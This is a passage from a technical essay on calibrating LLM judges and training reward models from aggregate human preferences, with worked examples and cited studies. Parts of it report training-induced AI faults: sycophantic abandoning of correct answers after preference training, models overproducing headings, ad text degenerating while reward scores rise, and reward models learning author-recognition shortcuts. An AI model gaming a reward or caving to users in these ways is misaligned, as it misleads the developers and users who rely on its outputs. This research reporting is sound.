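Tasche's main point is that a known total doesn't determine the individual probabilities, because many transformations of them produce the same total. The table shows four such transformations for the earlier example. The last two halve or double the judge's log-odds, as might suit an overconfident or underconfident judge, and then apply a logit shift.

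| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's original probabilities | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Logit shift | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Multiply each by 2/2.6 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Halve the log-odds, then shift | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Double the log-odds, then shift | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

All four corrections give a total of two wins, apart from rounding, and favour A on the same two prompts. But A's chance of winning on the first prompt ranges from 67% to 95%, so someone who uses the probabilities to decide which verdicts need human review would choose differently depending on the correction.

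Tasche demonstrates this with an artificial example from banking. A model learns from borrowers of whom 1% default. The bank wants to apply it to a new group in which it expects 5% to default, but it doesn't yet know which borrowers will. Tasche applied eight corrections and compared them using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Without individual outcomes, he could only calculate the AUC that each set of adjusted probabilities would imply if it were correct.

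| Correction | Average probability of default | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (original borrowers) | 1.0% | 0.80 |
| Multiply, with a cap at 100% | 5.0% | 0.95 |
| Label-shift formula | 6.0% | 0.93 |
| Logit shift | 5.0% | 0.93 |
| Five methods designed to preserve AUC | 4.9% to 5.0% | 0.80 |

The label-shift formula calculates the change in odds from only the two default rates, 1% and 5%. If label shift held, the adjusted scores would average 5%. They average 6%, so the assumption is false here. The logit shift adjusts the constant until the average is 5%, which hides the mismatch. Anyone who knows the win rate on a judge's calibration data can run the same check by calculating the constant from the two win rates before fitting it to the total.

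The logit shift also implies that the model is much better at identifying defaulters in the new group than in the old one, with an AUC of 0.93 instead of 0.80. Nothing in the example supports this improvement. Tasche therefore prefers methods that match the total and keep the AUC at its original value. Most of these methods stretch or compress the scores as well as shifting them. A constant AUC is also an assumption, although a more cautious one. Using such a method for a judge would require an earlier set of individual human labels to calculate the original AUC.

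### Better calibration, the same discrimination

A logit shift changes every probability but never the order of the prompts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of calibrating judges, state the general result that no strictly increasing transformation changes a judge's AUC, if the AUC comes from actual labels. (Tasche's figures vary because he calculated them from the adjusted probabilities.)

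The shift can still correct many individual verdicts if the judge gives A higher probabilities on the prompts where people prefer A. The earlier judge gives A a 0.95 chance on the 600 prompts where people prefer A and 0.75 on the other 400. It names A every time, so 400 of its verdicts are wrong. Shifting its scores to a total of 600 changes the two probabilities to about 0.77 and 0.35, which makes all 1,000 verdicts right. A second judge that gives A a 0.87 chance on every prompt has the same average and also gets 400 verdicts wrong. The shift lowers its probability to 0.6 on every prompt, so it still names A every time and still gets 400 verdicts wrong. A developer can't tell from the averages alone which of these results to expect.

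Choosing between the judges by calibration error would even favour the wrong one. Calibration error is the average difference between a judge's probabilities and how often those cases turn out as predicted. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is at least as large as the difference between the judge's average probability and the true average. Before the shift, this difference is 0.27 for both judges. The shift reduces it to zero for both and turns the second judge into the perfectly calibrated but uninformative judge described earlier. The first judge's verdicts are all correct after the shift, but its calibration error only falls from 0.33 to 0.28, because its probabilities of 0.77 and 0.35 are still far from 1 and 0.

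If the average is already right, the shift does nothing, however wrong the individual probabilities are. Suppose a judge gives A a 0.75 chance on half the prompts and 0.25 on the other half, and people prefer A on 50% overall. The judge might be perfectly calibrated, or it might have the two halves reversed, with people preferring A on 25% of the first half and 75% of the second, for a calibration error of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same gap in averages can occur with a calibration error of either 0 or 0.5. Similarly, Rosenman and colleagues ran simulations where the voters were in the right order but their probabilities had the wrong distribution. They found that the shift improved the correlation with the true probabilities only when the original average was also wrong.

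When totals are known for separate groups, each group can have its own constant. Separate constants can correct errors that run in opposite directions in different groups, which a single constant can't, so Rosenman and colleagues recommend using the smallest groups with known totals, as long as they aren't tiny. Their results with 100 voters suggest that groups of that size are large enough for the approximation. With separate constants for code and chat, a coding prompt can move above or below a chat prompt, but the order within each group stays the same.

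Ties are another exception. If a judge can answer A, B or tie, and the human totals cover all three, the correction multiplies each outcome's probability by its own factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This can change the order of the prompts when they are ranked by A's probability. Suppose a judge gives A and B 0.5 each on one prompt, and on another gives A 0.45, B 0.05 and a tie 0.5. If people choose ties less often than the judge, the factor for ties might be 0.2 and the others 1. A's probability stays at 0.5 on the first prompt but rises from 0.45 to 0.75 on the second. The new order depends on the assumption that the judge overuses ties to the same degree on every prompt.

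### Matching a whole distribution of ratings

A judge that rates responses from 1 to 5 can differ from people in more than its average. It might give nearly everything a 4, for instance, where people use the whole scale. If the distribution of human ratings is known, quantile matching can correct the judge's distribution to fit it. Each judge score is replaced by the human rating at the same percentile:

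g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

Here F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human rating at the same percentile of the human distribution. If 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 30% of human ratings are 2 or lower, a judge's 3 becomes a 2. The calculation doesn't require matching human ratings to responses, so it also corrects individual scores using aggregate human data.

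*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of correcting judges' ratings, including quantile matching. Its five datasets had human ratings on a five-point scale and covered tasks such as news summarisation and conversation. Four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, produced most of the roughly 62,600 ratings. On the 30% of the data set aside for testing, quantile matching reduced the median error by 31%, from about 0.77 points to 0.53, and raised the share of exact matches from about 42% to 55%.

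Correction did not improve the judges' rankings of responses. Across all methods and datasets, the median Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.494 both before and after correction. This is expected for quantile matching, which can create ties but can't put a lower-scored response above a higher-scored one. Some of the other methods could have changed the order, but they didn't improve the correlation either.

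Methods that did use the pairing of judge scores with human ratings had median errors of 0.52 at best, so the pairing added little. This is probably because most of the methods use only the judge's score for a response, so they adjust every 4 in the same way, whether or not the response deserved it. Much of the difference between large and small judges also came from how they used the rating scale, since correction closed about 84% of the gap in error between GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b.

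Even with the right distribution, individual scores can be inaccurate. After perfect matching, the judge's scores and the human ratings have the same mean and variance, σ². If the correlation between them is ρ, their mean squared difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Giving every response the average human rating gives a mean squared difference of σ², so the matched scores are better than this constant guess only if ρ is above 0.5. Subasic and colleagues report rank correlations and absolute errors, so the comparison is approximate, but a median correlation of 0.494 suggests that in many of their tests the matched scores were little better than a constant guess by this measure.

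A method designed to minimize the error on each response will usually pull scores towards the average, which makes their distribution too narrow. In the same study, isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve to paired ratings, reduced the median error by 26% but moved the distribution of scores about 9% further from the human one. The better choice depends on whether the scores will be used to assess individual responses or to describe the whole set.

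Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested a simpler correction that matches only the mean and the spread. If a judge's scores have mean m and standard deviation s, and human scores have mean M and standard deviation S, a judge score c becomes M + (S/s)(c − m). They fitted this on 32 recorded conversations between strangers, using the speakers' own ratings as the human scores. On other conversations from the same collection, the average distance between the judges' score distributions and the human one fell from 0.69 to 0.48. Matching the lowest and highest scores instead increased the distance, probably because these depend on only a few conversations.

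They then applied the correction to 200 calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. The average distance between the judges' score distributions for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But the judges were poor at telling which agent in a pair of calls had handled the task better. Their accuracy ranged from 38% to 65%, compared with 65% for always choosing the shorter call and 84% for human raters. Rescaling a judge's scores can't improve these comparisons because it keeps the scores in the same order.

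The closer distributions are also weak evidence that the judges came to measure the same thing. The human scores for the 32 conversations varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. Compressing all the judges' scores into a similarly narrow range would bring their distributions together even if the judges disagreed about every conversation.

Both kinds of matching assume that the judge and people rated equally good material. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a benchmark of personality traits in language models, uses quantile mapping to place judges' scores on a scale derived from 94 people's self-descriptions. If the true traits behind the two sets of scores are distributed differently, the mapping hides the difference. If people rated system A's responses and a judge rated system B's, matching the distributions would make the two systems look equally good even if B were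 much better.

### The shift inside a reward model

Because differences between a reward model's scores are log-odds, dividing the odds by a is the same as subtracting log a from the score of every response by A:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − log a if A wrote y, and r′(x, y) = r(x, y) otherwise

In the four-prompt example, log a is about 0.74, so each of A's responses loses 0.74 points. Adding 0.74 to each of B's instead would have the same effect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also writes the Bradley–Terry model in terms of positive strengths, the exponentials of the scores. In that form, the shift divides the strength of each of A's responses by 2.09.

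The correction changes comparisons between A and B but not between two responses by the same system. Because all of A's scores drop by the same amount, a developer who keeps only A's highest-scoring response would make the same choice as before, and training A on the adjusted scores wouldn't teach it anything new about which of its responses are better.

The shift matters when responses from both systems are compared, for example when a developer chooses the best response to each prompt from either system. Some of A's responses will then lose to B's when they would have won before. If the reward model had overrated all of A's responses equally, the new choices will tend to be better. But if it had overrated only A's long responses, the shift will penalise the short ones too, and the long ones may still score too high. The shift will also give identical responses different scores if one came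 from A and the other from B.

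## Labelling single responses with a group result

A logit shift keeps the judge's ordering of the prompts. A cruder correction is to discard the judge and mark A's response as better on all 1,000 prompts because people preferred A overall. This commits the ecological fallacy. Developers have still trained good models on very similar labels, which can move a model in the right direction on average even though they are a poor guide to any single response.

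### How often a copied verdict is right

People preferred A on 600 prompts, so 600 of the copied labels are right and 400 are wrong. In general, if A's win rate is h, copying the majority verdict gives labels whose accuracy is h or 1 − h, whichever is larger. This accuracy is known exactly from the total, but the judge in the example is known only to agree with people on between 300 and 900 prompts. Copying is more accurate than the judge only if the judge agrees with people on fewer than 600. A judge with the median kappa in Han and Kim's study would agree on about 640 and do slightly better than copying.

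Accuracy flatters the copied labels, though. Their kappa is zero, because marking A as the winner everywhere matches people's preferences exactly as often as chance predicts. All 400 errors also favour A, so the labels imply a win rate of 100%, much further from the truth than the judge's 70%. (A soft label of 0.6 on every pair would at least keep the average right.)

Copying works better when one system is clearly superior. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of reward models for generated video, suggests how accurate copying can be. In one benchmark of human preferences, the video generators' win rates ranged from 16.8% to 80.9%. A rule that doesn't use the videos, and picks whichever generator won more often against the other in the rest of the data, matched 74.1% to 78.2% of the human labels, depending on the benchmark. It was more accurate on every benchmark than VideoReward, a reward model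 that does use the videos.

Using smaller groups can also make copied labels more accurate. In the earlier split, people preferred A on 90% of 500 coding prompts and 30% of 500 chat prompts. Giving every prompt its group's winner marks A as better on coding and B as better on chat, which is right on 450 + 350 = 800 prompts, compared with 600 without the split. As long as the group totals are exact, splitting never lowers accuracy, but it raises accuracy only if the winner differs between groups. If people preferred A on 70% of coding prompts and 50% of chat prompts, the labels would still be right on 600.

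### Recognising the system

The 1,000 copied labels all mark A's response as preferred. If a reward model trained on them can distinguish A's responses from B's, it can fit the labels without judging quality. Scoring each of A's responses five points above B's lowers the training loss to 0.007, and a larger gap lowers it further. The model then gives A's response a more than 99% chance of being preferred, although people preferred it on only 60% of prompts.

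With people's individual votes, recognising the system would lower the model's loss much less. The best constant gap would be 0.41 points, which corresponds to a 60% chance that A wins, and the loss would stay at 0.67 unless the model learned something about where A loses. The copied labels omit A's 400 losses and would be the same if A had won 51% or 99% of the time.

It is possible to work out exactly what a sufficiently flexible reward model learns. Let p_A(y) and p_B(y) be the probabilities that A and B write response y to a given prompt. If one of two responses, y and y′, came from A and the other from B, the odds that A wrote y are

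[p_A(y) / p_B(y)] ÷ [p_A(y′) / p_B(y′)]

The Bradley–Terry formula sets the log of these odds equal to r(y) − r(y′), so the best-fitting reward is

r(y) = log [p_A(y) / p_B(y)] + constant

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) states the same result. The score measures how strongly a response indicates that A wrote it.

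No label compares two responses by A, but the reward model will still rank them. Suppose A writes one response with a probability of 2% and B writes it with a probability of 1%, while A writes another with a probability of 1% and B with 5%. The first scores 2.3 points higher, which the formula converts to a 91% chance that people prefer it. This ranking might be good if A wins because its answers are more often correct, since correct answers would then be typical of A. But it might equally reward A's favourite opening phrase, and we can't tell which from the labels.

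Surface habits are often enough to identify a system. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points. If A's responses have it with probability p_A and B's with probability p_B, independently, then guessing the copied label from the feature alone is right with probability

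½ + ½ |p_A − p_B|

If A uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and B in 30%, bullet points predict 75% of the copied labels. They would predict only 55% of people's actual votes if people didn't care about bullet points. Adding more prompts doesn't weaken this shortcut, because A and B still use bullet points at different rates in the new responses. The shortcut can remain even if A and B use bullet points equally often overall. If A uses them more in code and B uses them more in chat, a model that can tell code from chat can use both differences.

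Curci and colleagues also tested how easily a simple classifier could identify the source of real responses. They trained it on 11 formatting features, excluding length, to separate chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. Its AUC was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 (perfect separation) for another.

Reward models also learn from ordinary human votes to recognise which model wrote a response, though this shortcut predicts those votes less well than it predicts copied labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models trained on two human preference datasets had memorised features such as the identity of the responding model. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. Recognising the model is enough to predict every copied label, so a reward model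 could predict all the held-out ones and still agree with people on only 60% of prompts.

### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, labelled about 265,000 pairs of responses without assessing any of the responses. For each prompt, they generated one response with Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and one with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They always marked the larger model's response as better. The larger model is better on average, scoring 57.5 across 11 benchmarks against 45.8 for the smaller one.

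They used the pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones without first training a separate reward model. For comparison, the original Tülu 3 data contain responses from much stronger models, and rating those responses with GPT-4o cost about $10,000.

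| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The trained model scored about six points higher than the better of the two models whose responses it had learned from. In another test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the preferred responses in a dataset from weaker models, and its average on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average to 64.5. They conclude that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even if it could already write something better than either.

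GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, so relabelling changed about a fifth of the labels, but the average moved by only half a point. The size rule may agree with people at a different rate. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. If that figure held for GPT-4o on these pairs, the size rule would agree with people on between 45.5% and 84.5% of them, according to the bounds used earlier for a judge's agreement.

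Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own responses paired with those of the weaker Llama 3.2 3B. Training it to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. In a control experiment, training with the labels reversed lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2. These changes are small, but they suggest that the gain depended on which responses were preferred, not just on preference training.

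Preferring responses from the group with the higher average quality didn't always improve the trained model. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always preferring the larger model's responses. Gains mostly grew with the difference in average quality until the difference reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But preferring the 72B model over the 32B or the 14B model left Tülu worse than it started. Training lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this taught Tülu to avoid good behaviour because both were much better than its own responses. They leave open which other properties a useful difference needs.

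### Why wrong labels can still help

Geng and colleagues also prove that noisy labels of this kind can improve a student that is already better than both of its teachers, the models that supply the paired answers. The proof is for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each example x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the correct answer is 1 if a weighted sum of them, ⟨θ*, x⟩, is positive and 0 otherwise. The student and the two teachers each have their own weights, and the accuracy of each depends only on the angle between its weights and θ*, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°.

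On every example, training makes the stronger teacher's answer more probable and the weaker teacher's less so. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from disagreements. Averaged over all examples, its weights move in the direction v = θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the stronger and weaker teacher, scaled to length one. This move improves the student, at least at first, if

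(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ ⟨e₀, e_v⟩

Here α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles for the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. The vectors e₀ and e_v are the components of the student's weights (also scaled to length one) and of v that are perpendicular to θ*, so they contribute only errors. The left side is the useful signal from the difference between the teachers. The right side measures how much training would reinforce mistakes the student already makes.

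Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, the stronger teacher is right in about 61% of their disagreements, close to the accuracy of the copied labels in the running example. The useful signal is 0.096. If the teachers' errors are also unrelated to the student's, the right side is zero, so training helps. If only the stronger teacher's errors resemble the student's, training does harm when the cosine between their error directions exceeds about 0.25.

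In a space with many dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teachers with these accuracies would improve this student. The assumption of random choice is doubtful for language models, which may well share mistakes if they learned from similar text.

The theorem also guarantees less than the benchmark results might suggest. With unrelated errors, the largest possible improvement in this example is from 80% to about 80.2%. Training must also stop in time, because if it continued indefinitely, the student's weights would end up pointing along v and its accuracy would fall to about 57%. A model that started with no knowledge and learned only from these labels would also reach about 57%, which is worse than either teacher, even though the same labels can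 slightly improve a competent student.

A reward model is closer to the second case. It starts from a capable language model, but it has to learn what to reward from the labels. It can also take a shortcut by recognising a response's author from its style, which the theorem rules out because each answer there is only a 0 or a 1.

### What better benchmark scores say about the labels

Other researchers have repeated the basic result. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning, using pairs in which a 7B model's solution was always labelled better than a 3B model's. Training on DeepSeek-R1's much stronger solutions, labelled by checking the final answers, gave similar results. The open language model Olmo 3 was trained both on pairs labelled by which model wrote each response and on pairs labelled by a GPT judge.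 *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the two kinds of data improved different tasks and worked best together.

These gains don't establish that the individual labels were right. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked the labels directly, using questions with known answers and seven pairs of models, each pair from the same family. In every pair, the larger model was correct more often, by 6 to 8 percentage points on reasoning questions and 14 to 16 points on questions that required searching for information. Labels could be checked only for the 18% to 24% of response pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. In those pairs, the label favoring the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search questions but only about two-thirds of the time on reasoning questions.

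The difference in average accuracy would not have shown this. If the two responses can be told apart in a share s of the pairs, and a share q of those pairs are labelled correctly, the difference is s(2q − 1). A seven-point difference could mean that the responses can be told apart in 7% of pairs and all of those pairs are labelled correctly, or that they can be told apart in 20% and 67.5% of those are labelled correctly. Even so, all seven sets of pairs improved the 8-billion-parameter models that Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained on them.

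Lee and colleagues tested deliberately wrong labels. They used solutions from a single 4B model to build four sets of pairs from the same 3,500 problems. One set always preferred a solution with an incorrect answer to one with a correct answer. The student averaged about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, depending on the set. Preferring correct to incorrect answers worked best, but the reversed labels also raised the score. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Some of the gain might also come from preference training itself, although the reversed-label control in the original study found no such benefit. Either way, a better score after training is weak evidence that the labels were correct.

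Curci and colleagues found that the benefit can disappear. In a dataset where a judge had ranked responses from many models, they replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. The original data improved all six models they trained. Pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of the six worse, and the others gained little or nothing. Other pairs of models did only slightly better. For a seventh model, which the original prompts had been designed for, the judge-ranked data raised scores by 4.8 points on average, while the larger-smaller pairs lowered them by 0.14.

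During training, the models separated chosen from rejected responses much more accurately with the fixed pairs than with the judge-ranked data, even though their benchmark scores improved less. This would be expected if they were learning to recognise the source of each response. Length may be part of the explanation. The larger model's response was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs, whereas in Geng and colleagues' best dataset the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average. Length can't be the whole explanation, because responses in the OLMo 2 pairs barely differed in length and these pairs also gave poor results.

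Drawing the responses from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, raised the average gain for three of four students. For Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. A larger pool makes it less useful to recognize which model wrote a response, because a model that wins in one pair can lose in another. The shortcut remains if better models share a habit, such as writing longer answers.

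The difference between a better model's responses and a worse model's also includes the better model's faults. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 forms of objection. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. In nearly half of the training data, a response from Qwen3 32B was labelled as preferred over one from Qwen3 0.6B, and Qwen3 32B gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6%.

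The fault was not visible in individual examples. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of these showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't help. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Qwen3 32B is better overall, but labelling all its responses as preferred also rewards whatever else distinguishes them.

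Geng and colleagues had seen a similar effect on safety. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B model, and training on that pair lowered Tülu's average score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts may account for some of the drop.

A separate reward model trained on these labels could do more damage, because developers optimise against it. An experiment by Geng and colleagues suggests how. They trained a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two. The model then wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading, because the labels indicated that more headings were better but not how many to use.

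### When the average belongs to one response

Some aggregates can be copied to a single response quite safely. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used one, the click-through rate, to train a model that rewrites advertisers' text. The click-through rate is the share of an advert's appearances that lead to a click. It is an average over thousands of people, but they all saw the same text, so the average describes a single response.

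An advert's click-through rate depends on its picture, product and audience as well as its text. Jiang and colleagues therefore used past adverts for which the advertiser had written several versions of the main text and kept everything else the same, including the targeting criteria. They paired English versions of the same advert that had each been shown at least 2,000 times, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They then trained a reward model on the resulting 7 million or so pairs with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. They also trained a model to predict each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ordering similar texts.

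The reward model put 57% of held-out pairs in the right order, which is not much better than a coin toss, but some of the labels must be wrong by chance. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each appears 2,000 times, the better one will come out ahead only about 71% of the time. More appearances would fix this kind of error, but not the 400 errors in the running example, which would remain however precisely we knew A's win rate. A possible bias is harder to remove. Meta's system learns which version performs best and adjusts what it shows, so two versions may have reached different kinds of people even with the same targeting.

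Jiang and colleagues then trained the text-writing model to score highly on the reward model, with penalties for long texts and for differing too much from the original model. Eventually, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant while their scores kept rising. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the text-writing model.

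For ten weeks in early 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained to imitate well-written adverts. The new model raised click-through rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03), with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%. Advertisers who had it also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts. The experiment is good evidence that the reward model was useful, because it measured real clicks, not a score. It doesn't show that click-through rates are better training data than individual human ratings, because no group of advertisers received a model trained on such ratings.

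An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2023), proposes applying the same idea to conversations, where people rarely see identical text from beginning to end. It uses an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. In the paper's example, two versions of a character's dialogue in a text-based game differ in only one turn, and the outcome is a business measure such as the share of users who return. If one group does significantly better, the turn its users saw becomes the preferred response in the training data for a reward model.

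Han, Wei and colleagues avoid using individual users' outcomes because too many other things affect those outcomes. A player may stop playing because of a new job, regardless of what the character said. Random assignment balances such influences across the two groups. The researchers discard a test or add users if the result is not significant or the groups are too small to detect the difference reliably.

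A single label can require about 66,000 users. The standard formula that Han, Wei and colleagues use gives about 33,000 users in each of the two groups to detect a rise in the return rate from 30% to 31%, with 5% significance and 80% power. Meta, by contrast, could reuse comparisons that advertisers had already made.

Like copying a win rate, the two methods label a single piece of text with a group result, but they average over different things.

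| Aggregate | What varies within the average | What gets the label | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over 1,000 prompts | Responses and raters | Every response by the winner | The winner's responses are not all better |
| Click-through rate of an advert | People | The text they all saw | Chance and differences in audience |
| A/B test of one changed turn | People | The changed turn | Chance, and use of the turn in other conversations |
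| A/B test of a new version of an assistant | People and responses | Every response by the better version | The better version's responses are not all better |

Copying a group result onto a single response is safest when the response stays the same and only the people vary, because more data then make the label more reliable. The label still records only what most people want. If 600 of 1,000 people prefer one answer to another, the label is wrong for the other 400.

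A new version of an assistant typically changes almost every reply, so adding more users to a test of it won't reveal which replies were better. Holding all but one turn fixed avoids this problem in a scripted game, but in an open conversation a changed reply also changes what the user says next. The test can then measure the total effect of the change, including everything that follows, but it can't show whether the same reply would be better in another conversation.

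## Training an individual-level model from group proportions

Copying a group's result to its examples gives them all the same label. A developer can instead treat the result as a total that a model's predictions for the group must add up to, while letting the predictions differ between examples. Machine-learning researchers call this learning from label proportions. The developer sees the features of every example but only the proportion of each label in each group, or "bag", and wants a model that labels individual examples correctly.

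Elections are again the classic case, but much recent work comes from online advertising. Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* that some web browsers now report to advertisers how many of a group of ad clicks led to a purchase, but not which ones. Advertisers still want a prediction for each click. For preferences, an example would be a prompt with two responses, with the text as its features and a label of 1 if a person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise.

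### Two ways to use a proportion

Take a bag of k examples in which a share s have the label 1, and let f(x) be the probability of label 1 that a model predicts for example x. With squared error, the two common training losses are:

bag-level loss = (s − average of f(x) over the bag)²

instance-level loss = average of (s − f(x))² over the bag

The bag-level loss, also called proportion matching, depends only on the model's average prediction. The instance-level loss gives every example its bag's average as a label, like the soft label of 0.6 mentioned earlier. Training minimises the average of either loss over all bags.

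Suppose a bag holds two prompts, and people preferred the first response on one of them. One model predicts 0.9 and 0.1, and another predicts 0.5 for both. Both models have zero bag-level loss. The instance-level loss is 0.16 for the first model and zero for the second, so minimising it favours the model that doesn't distinguish between the prompts.

In *Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024), this is a general result. For squared error,

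instance-level loss = bag-level loss + average of (f(x) − f̄)² over the bag

where f̄ is the model's average prediction in the bag. The extra term doesn't involve s. It penalises any difference between predictions within a bag, whether or not the difference is correct.

The penalty can still help when data are scarce, because it makes the model less sensitive to noise. Javanmard and colleagues calculate the errors exactly for linear regression with normally distributed features and bags formed without regard to the data. Proportion matching gives the right weights on average, but the estimates vary a lot. The instance-level loss gives steadier estimates, but even with unlimited data they are only 1/k of the true weights, because each example contributes only 1/k of its bag's average.

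Which error is worse depends on the amount of data and noise. With ten examples per bag and 20 examples per feature, their formula favours the instance-level loss if the noise variance is more than about 0.8 times the variance that the features explain. With 100 examples per feature, the noise variance must be more than seven times the explained variance.

They also tried adding only part of the penalty to the bag-level loss. When they trained a neural network to predict Boston house prices, omitting the penalty worked best for bags of 80 homes, the full penalty worked best for bags of 240, and a partial penalty worked best for sizes in between. The dataset has only 506 homes, so bags of 240 leave at most two labels to learn from, and it isn't surprising that the full penalty helped there.

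### An unbiased label from random bags

The instance-level loss shrinks the weights by a known factor, so it is possible to reverse the shrinkage. Suppose someone has sorted the examples into bags at random. For an example with label y,

ks = y + the number of 1s among the other k − 1 examples

If the share of 1s in the whole population is p, the other examples contribute (k − 1)p on average. Because the grouping is random, this holds whatever the features and label of the example itself. Subtracting their contribution gives a new label,

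ỹ = ks − (k − 1)p

which equals y on average. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, derive this correction and show that it works with any loss function. A developer who doesn't know p can estimate it by averaging the shares of all the bags.

With k = 10, p = 0.5 and s = 0.7, every example in the bag gets the new label 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, although seven have the true label 1 and three have the true label 0. In a bag with s = 0.3, every example gets −1.5. Neither value is a valid probability, but the new labels match the true labels on average. An example with the true label 1 is in a bag with 5.5 ones on average, so its new label averages 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. An example with the true label 0 is in a bag with 4.5 ones on average, so its new label averages 0.

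The correction matters most when a model must estimate how strongly a feature affects preferences. Suppose people prefer the first response 70% of the time when it is the only correct one. In bags with one such comparison and nine typical ones, the first response is preferred in an average of 52% of comparisons. The instance-level loss would therefore teach the model to predict 0.52 for the comparison of interest, while its corrected labels average 0.7.

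But each corrected label is very noisy. The labels of the other nine examples each have a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.25, so together they add a variance of 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5, which is larger than the difference between a label of 0 and a label of 1. A single bag therefore provides little information about any of its examples, so a model has to find patterns that persist over many bags.

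Labels outside the range from 0 to 1 also cause trouble in training. With a label of 2.5, the training loss is 2.5 times the loss for a label of 1 minus 1.5 times the loss for a label of 0. For a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, this equals log(1 + e^d) − 2.5d, where d is the first response's score minus the second's, and it falls without limit as d rises. If the model could memorise single comparisons, training would keep raising d for every comparison in the bag, including the three that the first response lost. Busa-Fekete and colleagues saw a mild form of this in image tests, where accuracy fell slightly as training continued, which they attributed to overfitting.

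### How many more examples it takes

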